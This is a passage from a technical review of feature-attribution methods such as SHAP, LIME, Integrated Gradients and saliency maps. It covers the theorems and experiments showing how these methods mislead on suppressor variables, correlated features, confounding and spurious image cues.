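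Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how large the suppressor's weight can become. In their model, the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal chance, X₁ is the outcome plus noise, and X₂ is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives X₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on X₁. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times that of X₁, the only informative feature, in absolute value. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a gradient explanation ranks the suppressor first. According to Haufe and colleagues, researchers have also proved that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations credit suppressors.

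The usual test of an attribution's faithfulness would not detect this. Researchers remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the model's predictions get worse. In the example, replacing X₂ with its average of zero moves the prediction from 1 to −2, a change of 3. Replacing X₁ moves it from 1 to 3, a change of 2. The test therefore ranks the features in the same order as SHAP. Some versions of the test retrain the model after each removal, but that makes no difference here because no model can recover Y from X₁ alone. Agreement between the test and SHAP is weak evidence that either is right because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, Shapley values also work by removing features and so have the same limitation.

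A defender can reply that the score correctly describes the model. Raising X₂ while holding X₁ fixed raises the output by the same amount, so +3 is a mistake only if someone reads it as a statement about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features that a model uses. They also mention a developer who needs this information to remove unused inputs. A score of zero for X₂ would mislead that developer, because the model predicts badly without X₂.

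But they question what "use" means here. The output always equals Y, so it is statistically independent of X₂. If X₂ itself rose by 1, and not just the number entered for it, X₁ would fall by 1 and the prediction would stay the same. Janzing's distinction between a fact and an entry resolves the apparent contradiction. The output doesn't depend on the fact, X₂ itself, because the model responds to the entry for it.

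The defender's reply justifies the calculation, but not the uses that designers advertise for the scores, because those uses depend on this distinction. A hiring model might put weight on an applicant's sex because sex predicts job performance in the training data, or because the weight cancels the effect of sex on another input, which makes the output less dependent on sex. A regulator who sees only the score can't tell which. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that doctors would use such scores to decide whether to trust a model. A doctor who did so with the blood-pressure model might reject it because age ranked high, even though the model is accurate because it adjusts for age.

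Replacing the black box with an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, does not remove the difficulty either. The formula X₁ + X₂ is about as transparent as a model can be, but the meaning of its weights depends on the data. If the features were independent, the weights would mean that each feature carries its own evidence about Y, whereas in the suppressor example one feature carries none of its own.

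Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, meets this requirement in their examples. X₂ has zero covariance with f, so it scores zero. However, in the bank example, where every customer with an overdraft had a credit card, Pattern would score the card and the overdraft equally even though the model ignored the card. The requirement is also only a necessary condition. A watermark that happens to appear on most images of diseased patients would satisfy it, because the watermark is associated with the disease.

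These proofs show that attributions can credit suppressors and how strongly they do so for given correlations, but not how often this happens. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real datasets, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

### When a score is no better than a guess

Defenders who reply this way assume that attributions at least describe the model reliably. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) challenge that assumption in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by asking whether a user can tell from SHAP or Integrated Gradients how changing one feature would affect the model's output.

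Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether entering a somewhat higher income would raise her approval score. The null hypothesis is that the score would rise, and the alternative is that it would fall. She sees only the attributions for her own application and uses some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models she considers possible, so a good rule has to work for every one.

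An applicant who ignores the chart and rejects the null hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. These add up to 1 for any p, which is what "random guessing" means in the theorem. If a rule extracts information from the chart, the sum should be above 1.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

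The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" class of models. Near the applicant's income, the class must include models with each of the behaviours she wants to tell apart. Further away, it must include models whose output follows simple bent lines. The baseline must also include some incomes from that further region. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the conditions on the models.

Three models with a single feature x show how the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Because there is only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must give it a score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

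| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| B: 2x up to x = 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| C: 2 − 3x up to x = 0.5, then x | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but raising x increases A's output and decreases B's. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs.

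The general proof has three steps:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any number as the score. By bending the model elsewhere, one can change its average output over the baseline until the feature has that score. Linearity extends this from models with one feature to models with many inputs.
2. Build one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and another that satisfies the alternative, and give them identical attributions.
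3. The applicant's rule can't distinguish the two models. If it rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when she sees these attributions, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so the sum is at most 1.

This result means that, without knowing more about the model, no one can guarantee that a rule based on attribution scores will do better than a coin toss in every case. It doesn't mean that people who read SHAP charts are right half the time.

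Despite the theorem, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both identify a linear model's behaviour correctly. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient also gives the right answer, as it does in the table, where the slopes at x = 1 are 1, −2 and 1. Knowing the training data or the learning algorithm might rule out models such as B and C. SHAP also still divides the gap between this prediction and the average one, as it is defined to do, but the theorem shows that this division doesn't answer the applicant's question.

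Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They first analysed the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and n is at least 2. At x = 1, under a condition on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time, even though the family is too simple for the theorem to apply.

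They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range on either side and recorded the output. From this they determined whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict both answers from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The test is still a fair one of how people use SHAP, although it favours local methods because it concerns small changes, whereas SHAP compares an example with the whole dataset.

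Bilodeau and colleagues discuss one such use, a study by Liu and colleagues of eligibility rules for cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. The theorem as stated covers features with a continuous range of values, so it does not directly apply to rules that a trial either applies or drops. But the inference is still unsafe, because a rule can have a Shapley value of zero even if it raises the ratio when combined with certain other rules and lowers it by the same amount without them.

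Their alternative is to run the model many times. To find out whether a feature affects the output, the user picks random values for it within the range of interest and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the feature has no effect, no run will show one, so the test never raises a false alarm. To guarantee that it will find a real effect, the user needs a limit L on how fast the output can change as the feature changes. For a range of size δ, n runs then detect an effect of at least ε with probability

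1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. When the user tests several features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

An applicant's SHAP chart doesn't answer her question about income, but the bank could easily answer it by running its model five times with different incomes entered. She can't do this herself unless the bank gives her access to the model. The result would still show only how the model's output changes when someone changes the income entry.

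### Counterexamples from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, compare Shapley values with a definition of explanation taken from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Each feature in the set is needed for that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature should have some importance if and only if it is relevant.

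One of their classifiers has three yes/no features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if x₂ and x₃ are both 0, 2 if only x₂ is 1, and 3 if x₃ is 1. For the input (1,0,0), the value of x₁ guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1.5, so the Shapley values must add up to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The values for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/24, −4/24 and −7/24, which gives the irrelevant x₃ seven times as much credit as x₁, the only relevant feature.

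A relevant feature can even score zero. Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1,1), x₁ = 1 again guarantees the prediction. If x₁ becomes known first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1. If it becomes known second, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ scores zero and x₂ gets the whole −0.5 difference between the prediction and the average output. These are exact Shapley values, so approximation error doesn't explain the result.

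A defender could object to averaging class labels as if they were quantities. If the numbers 0 to 4 are only names, it makes more sense to explain whether the output is class 1. Both models then reduce to "1 if x₁ = 1, otherwise 0", and the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and zero for every other feature.

That answer works for these examples but not in general. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four yes/no features and only two outputs. For the input they study, the values of the last three features guarantee the prediction, but the irrelevant first feature gets more credit than features that matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four up, some yes/no classifier gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score. *SHAP scores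 fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

A better defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a job and a clean record, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with a clean record but no job is refused. Having no job guarantees the refusal, so the clean record is irrelevant in the logical sense. The Shapley values are −3/8 for having no job and +1/8 for the clean record. The clean record's score is positive because a clean record improves an applicant's chances when their job status is unknown. Many people would consider that true and worth knowing, and the score is an error only if one assumes that an explanation should identify what guarantees the decision.

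This defence is much less convincing when a relevant feature scores zero. If one feature alone determines the prediction but has no bar on the chart, the chart will mislead almost anyone who reads it as a ranking of importance.

Huang and Marques-Silva support their definition of relevance by proving that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some minimal adversarial example. An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the prediction, and it is minimal when none of the alterations can be dropped. The result gives relevance a practical meaning, but it isn't independent support for the definition, because in their framework minimal adversarial examples determine the same relevant features as abductive explanations do.

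Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it can't rank features by the size of their effect. Another drawback is that the guarantee must hold for every possible input, including combinations of feature values that never occur. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the logical reasoning is computationally demanding.

### How much an explanation tells the user about the model

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether attributions can answer a particular question. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model that the user didn't already know.

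Günther and colleagues begin with the set of models that the user thinks possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The prediction rules out the models that would predict something else, and the explanation then rules out those that would produce a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels on n random inputs, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity.

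This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is faithful to the model but rules out no further models. Ruling out a few models may not be enough either. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at an input therefore excludes only the trees that jump exactly there. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before, so the explanation is not informative.

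For linear models, the prediction and gradient at one input determine the whole function. But if the user allows for tiny, steep wiggles around the straight line, the gradient is no longer informative, because it may reflect only a wiggle. It is also uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, and a limit on the size of the gradient doesn't change this. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how quickly it can change between inputs. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau's result that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because Günther and colleagues ask what the user learns about other inputs.

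Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses the model's behaviour across the data. A SHAP explanation of a model with d features gives the user d equations, one for each score, in 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. The scores depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can satisfy those constraints and still give almost any output on other inputs. With a fixed limit on depth, SHAP becomes informative if n is large enough.

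Correlated features cause another problem because interventional SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Günther and colleagues show that when two features are always equal, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on each cell of a grid.

They conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex models one input at a time is "doomed to fail", and that current local explanations are hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, whose Article 86 concerns explanations of individual decisions. The proofs support a narrower conclusion. By their standard, SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose components are deep trees, although each score in such a model is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average. An applicant who learns that her income contributed −6 points learns something true about her own case, even if she learns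 little about how the model treats other people. The standard is also lenient in one respect, because any reduction in complexity, however small, counts as informative.

Their results suggest two remedies. The developer could disclose and vouch for a property of the model, such as a limit on tree depth. Or the developer could certify that the explanation is stable, by stating a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. With such a certificate, gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. A bank could supply the certificate with its chart, but the applicant would have to trust that the bank or an auditor had checked it.

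### Methods that came before their questions

All these results test attributions against questions that the methods' designers did not formally set out to answer. Haufe and colleagues trace this to "algorithm-first" development, in which researchers invent a procedure and then look for uses for it. They note that the LIME paper never defines which features LIME should highlight. Importance is therefore defined as whatever the algorithm outputs, so nobody can say when the output is wrong.

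Haufe and colleagues regard the conditions in the Integrated Gradients paper, such as completeness, as useful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct or fit for a purpose. The proof that only Shapley values satisfy Lundberg and Lee's three conditions doesn't establish this either, because those conditions restrict how the scores behave without reference to what a user wants to find out.

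Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One is to derive the formula from properties that any acceptable version must have. The other is to show that independent attempts lead to the same result, as when mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of computability that proved equivalent. Attempts to define feature importance, by contrast, have led to different results. Bordt and colleagues think that counterfactuals and anchors, which are rules describing a region where the model nearly always gives the same label, do have clear meanings. An explanation with a clear meaning can still be uninformative, and Günther and colleagues prove that this is the case for anchors that allow exceptions when the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth.

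Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a developer should define the user's task first and then look for a method that solves it directly. Haufe and colleagues similarly propose finding out what users need to know and stating it as a formal problem before designing a method and testing it, partly on data where the right answer is known. They expect several definitions of a correct explanation, because a developer removing unused inputs, a doctor checking for confounded features and a regulator looking for discrimination need different information. They concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what its users meant, and they recommend that specialists from several fields agree on it with the people who will rely on it.

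## Tests where the right answer is known

Several research groups have tested attributions against a known answer by generating data or planting flaws in models. The known answer may be which features influence the outcome in the data, or which features the model uses.

### A simulated subscription business

SHAP's own documentation contains a test of this kind. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and three colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from eight features whether a customer would renew. How much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into also shaped the data, but these two variables were hidden from the model.

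SHAP ranked discount, advertising spend and reported bugs as the three most important features. Because the researchers had written the equations, they could change one feature, rerun the simulation and see what happened to renewals.

| Feature | What the SHAP scores suggest | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts reduce renewal | Small increase |
| Advertising spend | More spending increases renewal | None |
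| Reported bugs | More reports increase renewal | None |
| Regional economy | A stronger economy increases renewal | Increase, close to the SHAP curve |
| Sales calls | More calls increase renewal | Increase, larger than the SHAP curve |

The scores for discounts point the wrong way because the simulated sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who need the product less. Under the published equations, a customer whose need is one unit below zero gets an average discount of 31%, and a customer one unit above zero gets 19%. Each unit of need directly multiplies the odds of renewal by about 3.5, whereas going from no discount to the maximum of 50% multiplies them by 1.2. XGBoost's data has no column for need, so a large discount mostly identifies a customer who was likely to leave anyway. Need also explains the scores for bugs, because customers who need the product use it more, run into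 and report more bugs, and renew more often.

Advertising spend depends only on how much the customer uses the product and how recent the last upgrade was. Both affect renewal, and both are in the model's data. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, so it used advertising spend, the one column that summarised the other two. Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to spot. A manager would question a chart implying that more bugs increase renewals, but the same claim about advertising looks reasonable, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

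SHAP described the model accurately in all of these cases. XGBoost does predict fewer renewals at larger discounts, and this improves its forecasts as long as the sales staff don't change their habits. But the scores are misleading when somebody uses them to set discounts.

To recover the true effect of advertising, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the other features.
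2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of advertising spend that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second failed to predict.

If advertising increased renewals, customers who received more advertising than their usage and upgrades predicted should also have renewed more than expected. The test found no evidence of this (p = 0.85), which is consistent with the true effect of zero.

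For discounts, the same procedure gave a large negative effect, because nobody can control for a need that is missing from the data. Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment in such cases, such as giving discounts at random. Sales calls raise a different problem because they lead to other interactions that also encourage renewal. An analyst who controls for those interactions removes part of the calls' effect. Analysts who use double machine learning therefore still need to know which features cause the one under study and which result from it.

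Results from real records can't be checked against a known answer. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, used double machine learning on sales data from 2019 to 2024. Unresponsive sellers appeared to increase sales when they controlled for one other feature, but the effect turned negative when they controlled for three. They call the negative sign correct, but their only reason is that they expected it. An analyst who adds controls until the sign looks right could still get a wrong answer.

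### Correlated features in the Bank of England simulation

Dillon and colleagues designed their example to illustrate confounding, so it doesn't show how inaccurate attributions usually are. Cickovic and Serafino tried to measure this for correlated features in *Explainability in machine learning*, a study published on the Bank of England's staff blog in June 2026. Both work at the Bank, but the study gives their own view, not the Bank's. They generated two types of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one type and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 between pairs, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance.

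On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a gradient-boosting model (the family that includes XGBoost) and a neural network. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature changes) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling one column). Then they compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. They repeated all this 500 times.

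Agreement was close to 1 for every method when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, some of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods make it hard to see which features drive a model's behaviour. But they judge the methods against a ranking taken from the equation that generated the data, not from the models. When several columns carry overlapping information, a random forest may spread its splits over all of them. A chart that showed this would describe the forest correctly but still score badly in the benchmark.

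Linear regression could help to separate errors in the explanation from differences between the model and the data, because so many rows should pin down its coefficients. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its coefficient is

σ / √(n(1 − R²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of rows and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. With 50,000 rows and an R² as high as 0.9, this is only 0.014σ. The fitted model is then almost identical to the true equation, and interventional SHAP values scale with its coefficients. So the ranking should stay close to the true one if the features have similar spreads. A fall in agreement for linear regression would need another cause, such as unequal spreads, near-duplicate columns or a version of SHAP that uses conditional averages. The range of 0.3 to 0.8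 covers all the models together, so it doesn't settle whether agreement fell for linear regression too.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) generated 2,000 rows with ten features. Five had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the right order for linear regression, random forests and neural networks. They then gave two of the features with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance still gave the right order for linear regression, but for forests and networks it ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2.

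Hooker and Mentch trace the error to unrealistic rows, which shuffling creates just as interventional SHAP does. They trained a forest on 200 points where only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. Near the data, the forest's output correctly depended on the first feature alone. For rows with one feature high and the other low, which were rare in the data, the output also changed with the second feature, because each tree based its prediction on whichever distant points its splits grouped with the row. Shuffling therefore tested the forest where it had almost no data and had learned the wrong function. More training rows reduced the error, and removed it where the correlation was weak.

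The size of this effect varies. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes scores that restrict the shuffling. In one of its examples, extrapolation had little effect on the scores for a neural network and a random forest. On a housing dataset, the network depended most on road access and the tax rate, and the forest on the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents, so no single ranking derived from the data could be right for both.

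The Bank staff's simulation is good evidence against reading a chart from a complex model as a ranked list of what causes default, at least when the inputs are correlated, but weak evidence that the methods misdescribe the models. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features, such as those for credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one score per group. This would help with either problem, since a group's total depends less on how credit is split between near-duplicate features. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

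### Images with known informative pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, deliberately took the correct answers from the data. They generated two classes of 8 × 8-pixel images. The class affected pixels in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A second pattern, unrelated to the class, affected the upper-left and upper-right corners, which made the upper-right pixels suppressors.

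The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how often an informative pixel scored higher than an uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure and a perfect explanation gives 1. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost always right. Permutation importance scored the upper-right corner much higher than the lower-left corner, where the class signal appeared without interference. SHAP did moderately well, even with a setting that accounts for correlations. The covariance-based Pattern method came close to 1.

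Pattern succeeded partly because of the test's design, since the pixels counted as correct in these images are exactly those that vary with the class. PatternNet, a version for neural networks, also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map hardly resembled the image it was meant to explain.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

For photographs, nobody can usually list the pixels that a deep network ought to use. Researchers can still create situations in which a saliency map ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two such checks:

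- **Random weights:** replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and see whether the map changes.
- **Random labels:** shuffle the labels of the training images, train a network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, yet people often prefer them because they look sharper. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model, and got pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

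In an Integrated Gradients map of a bird photograph, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network's layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies each gradient by the input and so the picture shows through. The signs of the scores changed much faster, and their correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who judged the map by its outline could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a sensible explanation.

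Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of these failures. In a picture that shows only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a correct map should highlight. The maps of the trained and untrained networks would then look alike with any method. In one task designed to avoid this, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes (here the espresso) and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation did depend on the model in this test, since it highlighted both objects for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

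The objection refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where the maps of a working network and a random one still look the same. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the checks but are more concerned that the checks are too weak. On suitable tasks both methods pass, so the checks give no reason to prefer either.

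Researchers still use the checks and sometimes infer too much from them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights check to a newer type of image classifier, finds that the classifier's maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check can't establish that, because a map that changed at random with the weights would also pass.

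### Planted cues and the horse watermark

Unlike random weights, reliance on a spurious cue is a common fault in real models. A spurious cue is something in the training data that goes with the right answer but has no meaningful connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to see whether explanations would expose them. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. Other cues were stripes and a blurred background. They called a model spurious if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

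The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the tag.

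| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious and normal model, untagged image: similarity of their maps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlight a tag in an image whether or not the model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map resembled a map of the tag slightly more than the spurious model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove a fault. With the blurred background, no method worked reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

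Comparing maps of untagged images simulates the situation of a user who doesn't know about the cue and has no example of it. Adebayo and colleagues infer from these scores that the methods do not reveal unknown cues, but the scores don't clearly show this. For every method except guided backpropagation, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three image sets. That is weak similarity, so the spurious model's maps did look different from the normal model's. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between two separately trained networks. In any case, a user usually has only one model and cannot make this comparison.

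*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective when the cue is unknown. It proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation in that setting. Both positions could be right, since a statistical measure may detect differences between maps that a person looking at one model's maps would miss.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw only the predictions of a spurious model gave a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell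 to 2 only in the group that had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the cue, instead of saliency maps.

Saliency maps have nevertheless exposed a cue that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the pixels by passing it back through the model one layer at a time. For one classifier, a deep network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of model, they highlighted the lower-left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction of "horse" but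 not the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Defenders of attribution often cite this case. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an explanation can reveal the focus on the tag from a single test image. It can certainly raise the suspicion, but the cutting and pasting was needed to confirm it, because maps often highlighted a tag that the model ignored in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. Another group's heatmaps in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) also picked up the watermark, but by then the researchers knew it was there.

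Lapuschkin's success is compatible with the failures with planted cues. The horse photographs contained the tag, whereas users in the hardest test saw only images without the planted cue. The tag was also small, distinct and always in the same part of the image, unlike a blurred background. Lapuschkin and colleagues did miss another cue at first. They looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial border added to make each image square. They found this only after software had grouped heatmaps with similar patterns. Changing how they filled in the border markedly changed the network's output.

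People can therefore use attributions to find an unknown cue if it is visible in the images they examine, and if they study many maps and then test the model directly. A few famous discoveries don't show how many cues such searches miss. Most of these experiments also used image classifiers. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in a similar way and found that a method's success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

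### Different methods on the same prediction

When the right answer is unknown, researchers can still check whether different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods to rank the same features at the top, in the same order and with the same signs.

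The methods often fell short of this standard. On COMPAS records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so one method tended to rank features high that the other ranked low. Disagreement was stronger on German credit records, which have twenty features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their eleven top-ranked words in the same position.

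Images gave the best and worst results. LIME and KernelSHAP, which alter whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The methods disagree partly because they define attribution differently. On the COMPAS records, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. These can differ even in a linear model, where the output is sensitive to a feature with a large weight, but that feature contributes nothing when its value is zero.

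Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a simple formula to the model's output on altered inputs, yet their results agreed far less on text than on images. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and suggest that complex models are harder to approximate. A loan applicant whose existing debt ranks first by one method and fifth by another can't tell which of these reasons explains the difference.

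*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model rather than the explanation, by training it both to be accurate and to make explanation methods agree. The paper takes no position on how valuable the explanations are and treats them as one of several signals for checking a model. A bank that trained its model this way would get more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree because they share a fault. For instance, SHAP and LIME both assign importance to suppressor variables.

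## Uncertainty that an attribution leaves out

Suppose two banks each have a model that puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.80, against 0.50 for the average applicant. Both attribution charts show +0.20 for existing debt and +0.10 for late payments. Each bank then retrains its model many times on fresh samples of past customers. The first bank's retrained models all put the applicant's risk between 0.78 and 0.82. The second bank's range from 0.45 to 0.98, so some put her risk below the average. The original charts don't show this difference because an attribution divides up the output of one fixed model. Completeness guarantees that the bars add up to the gap of 0.30, but not that the gap is reliable.

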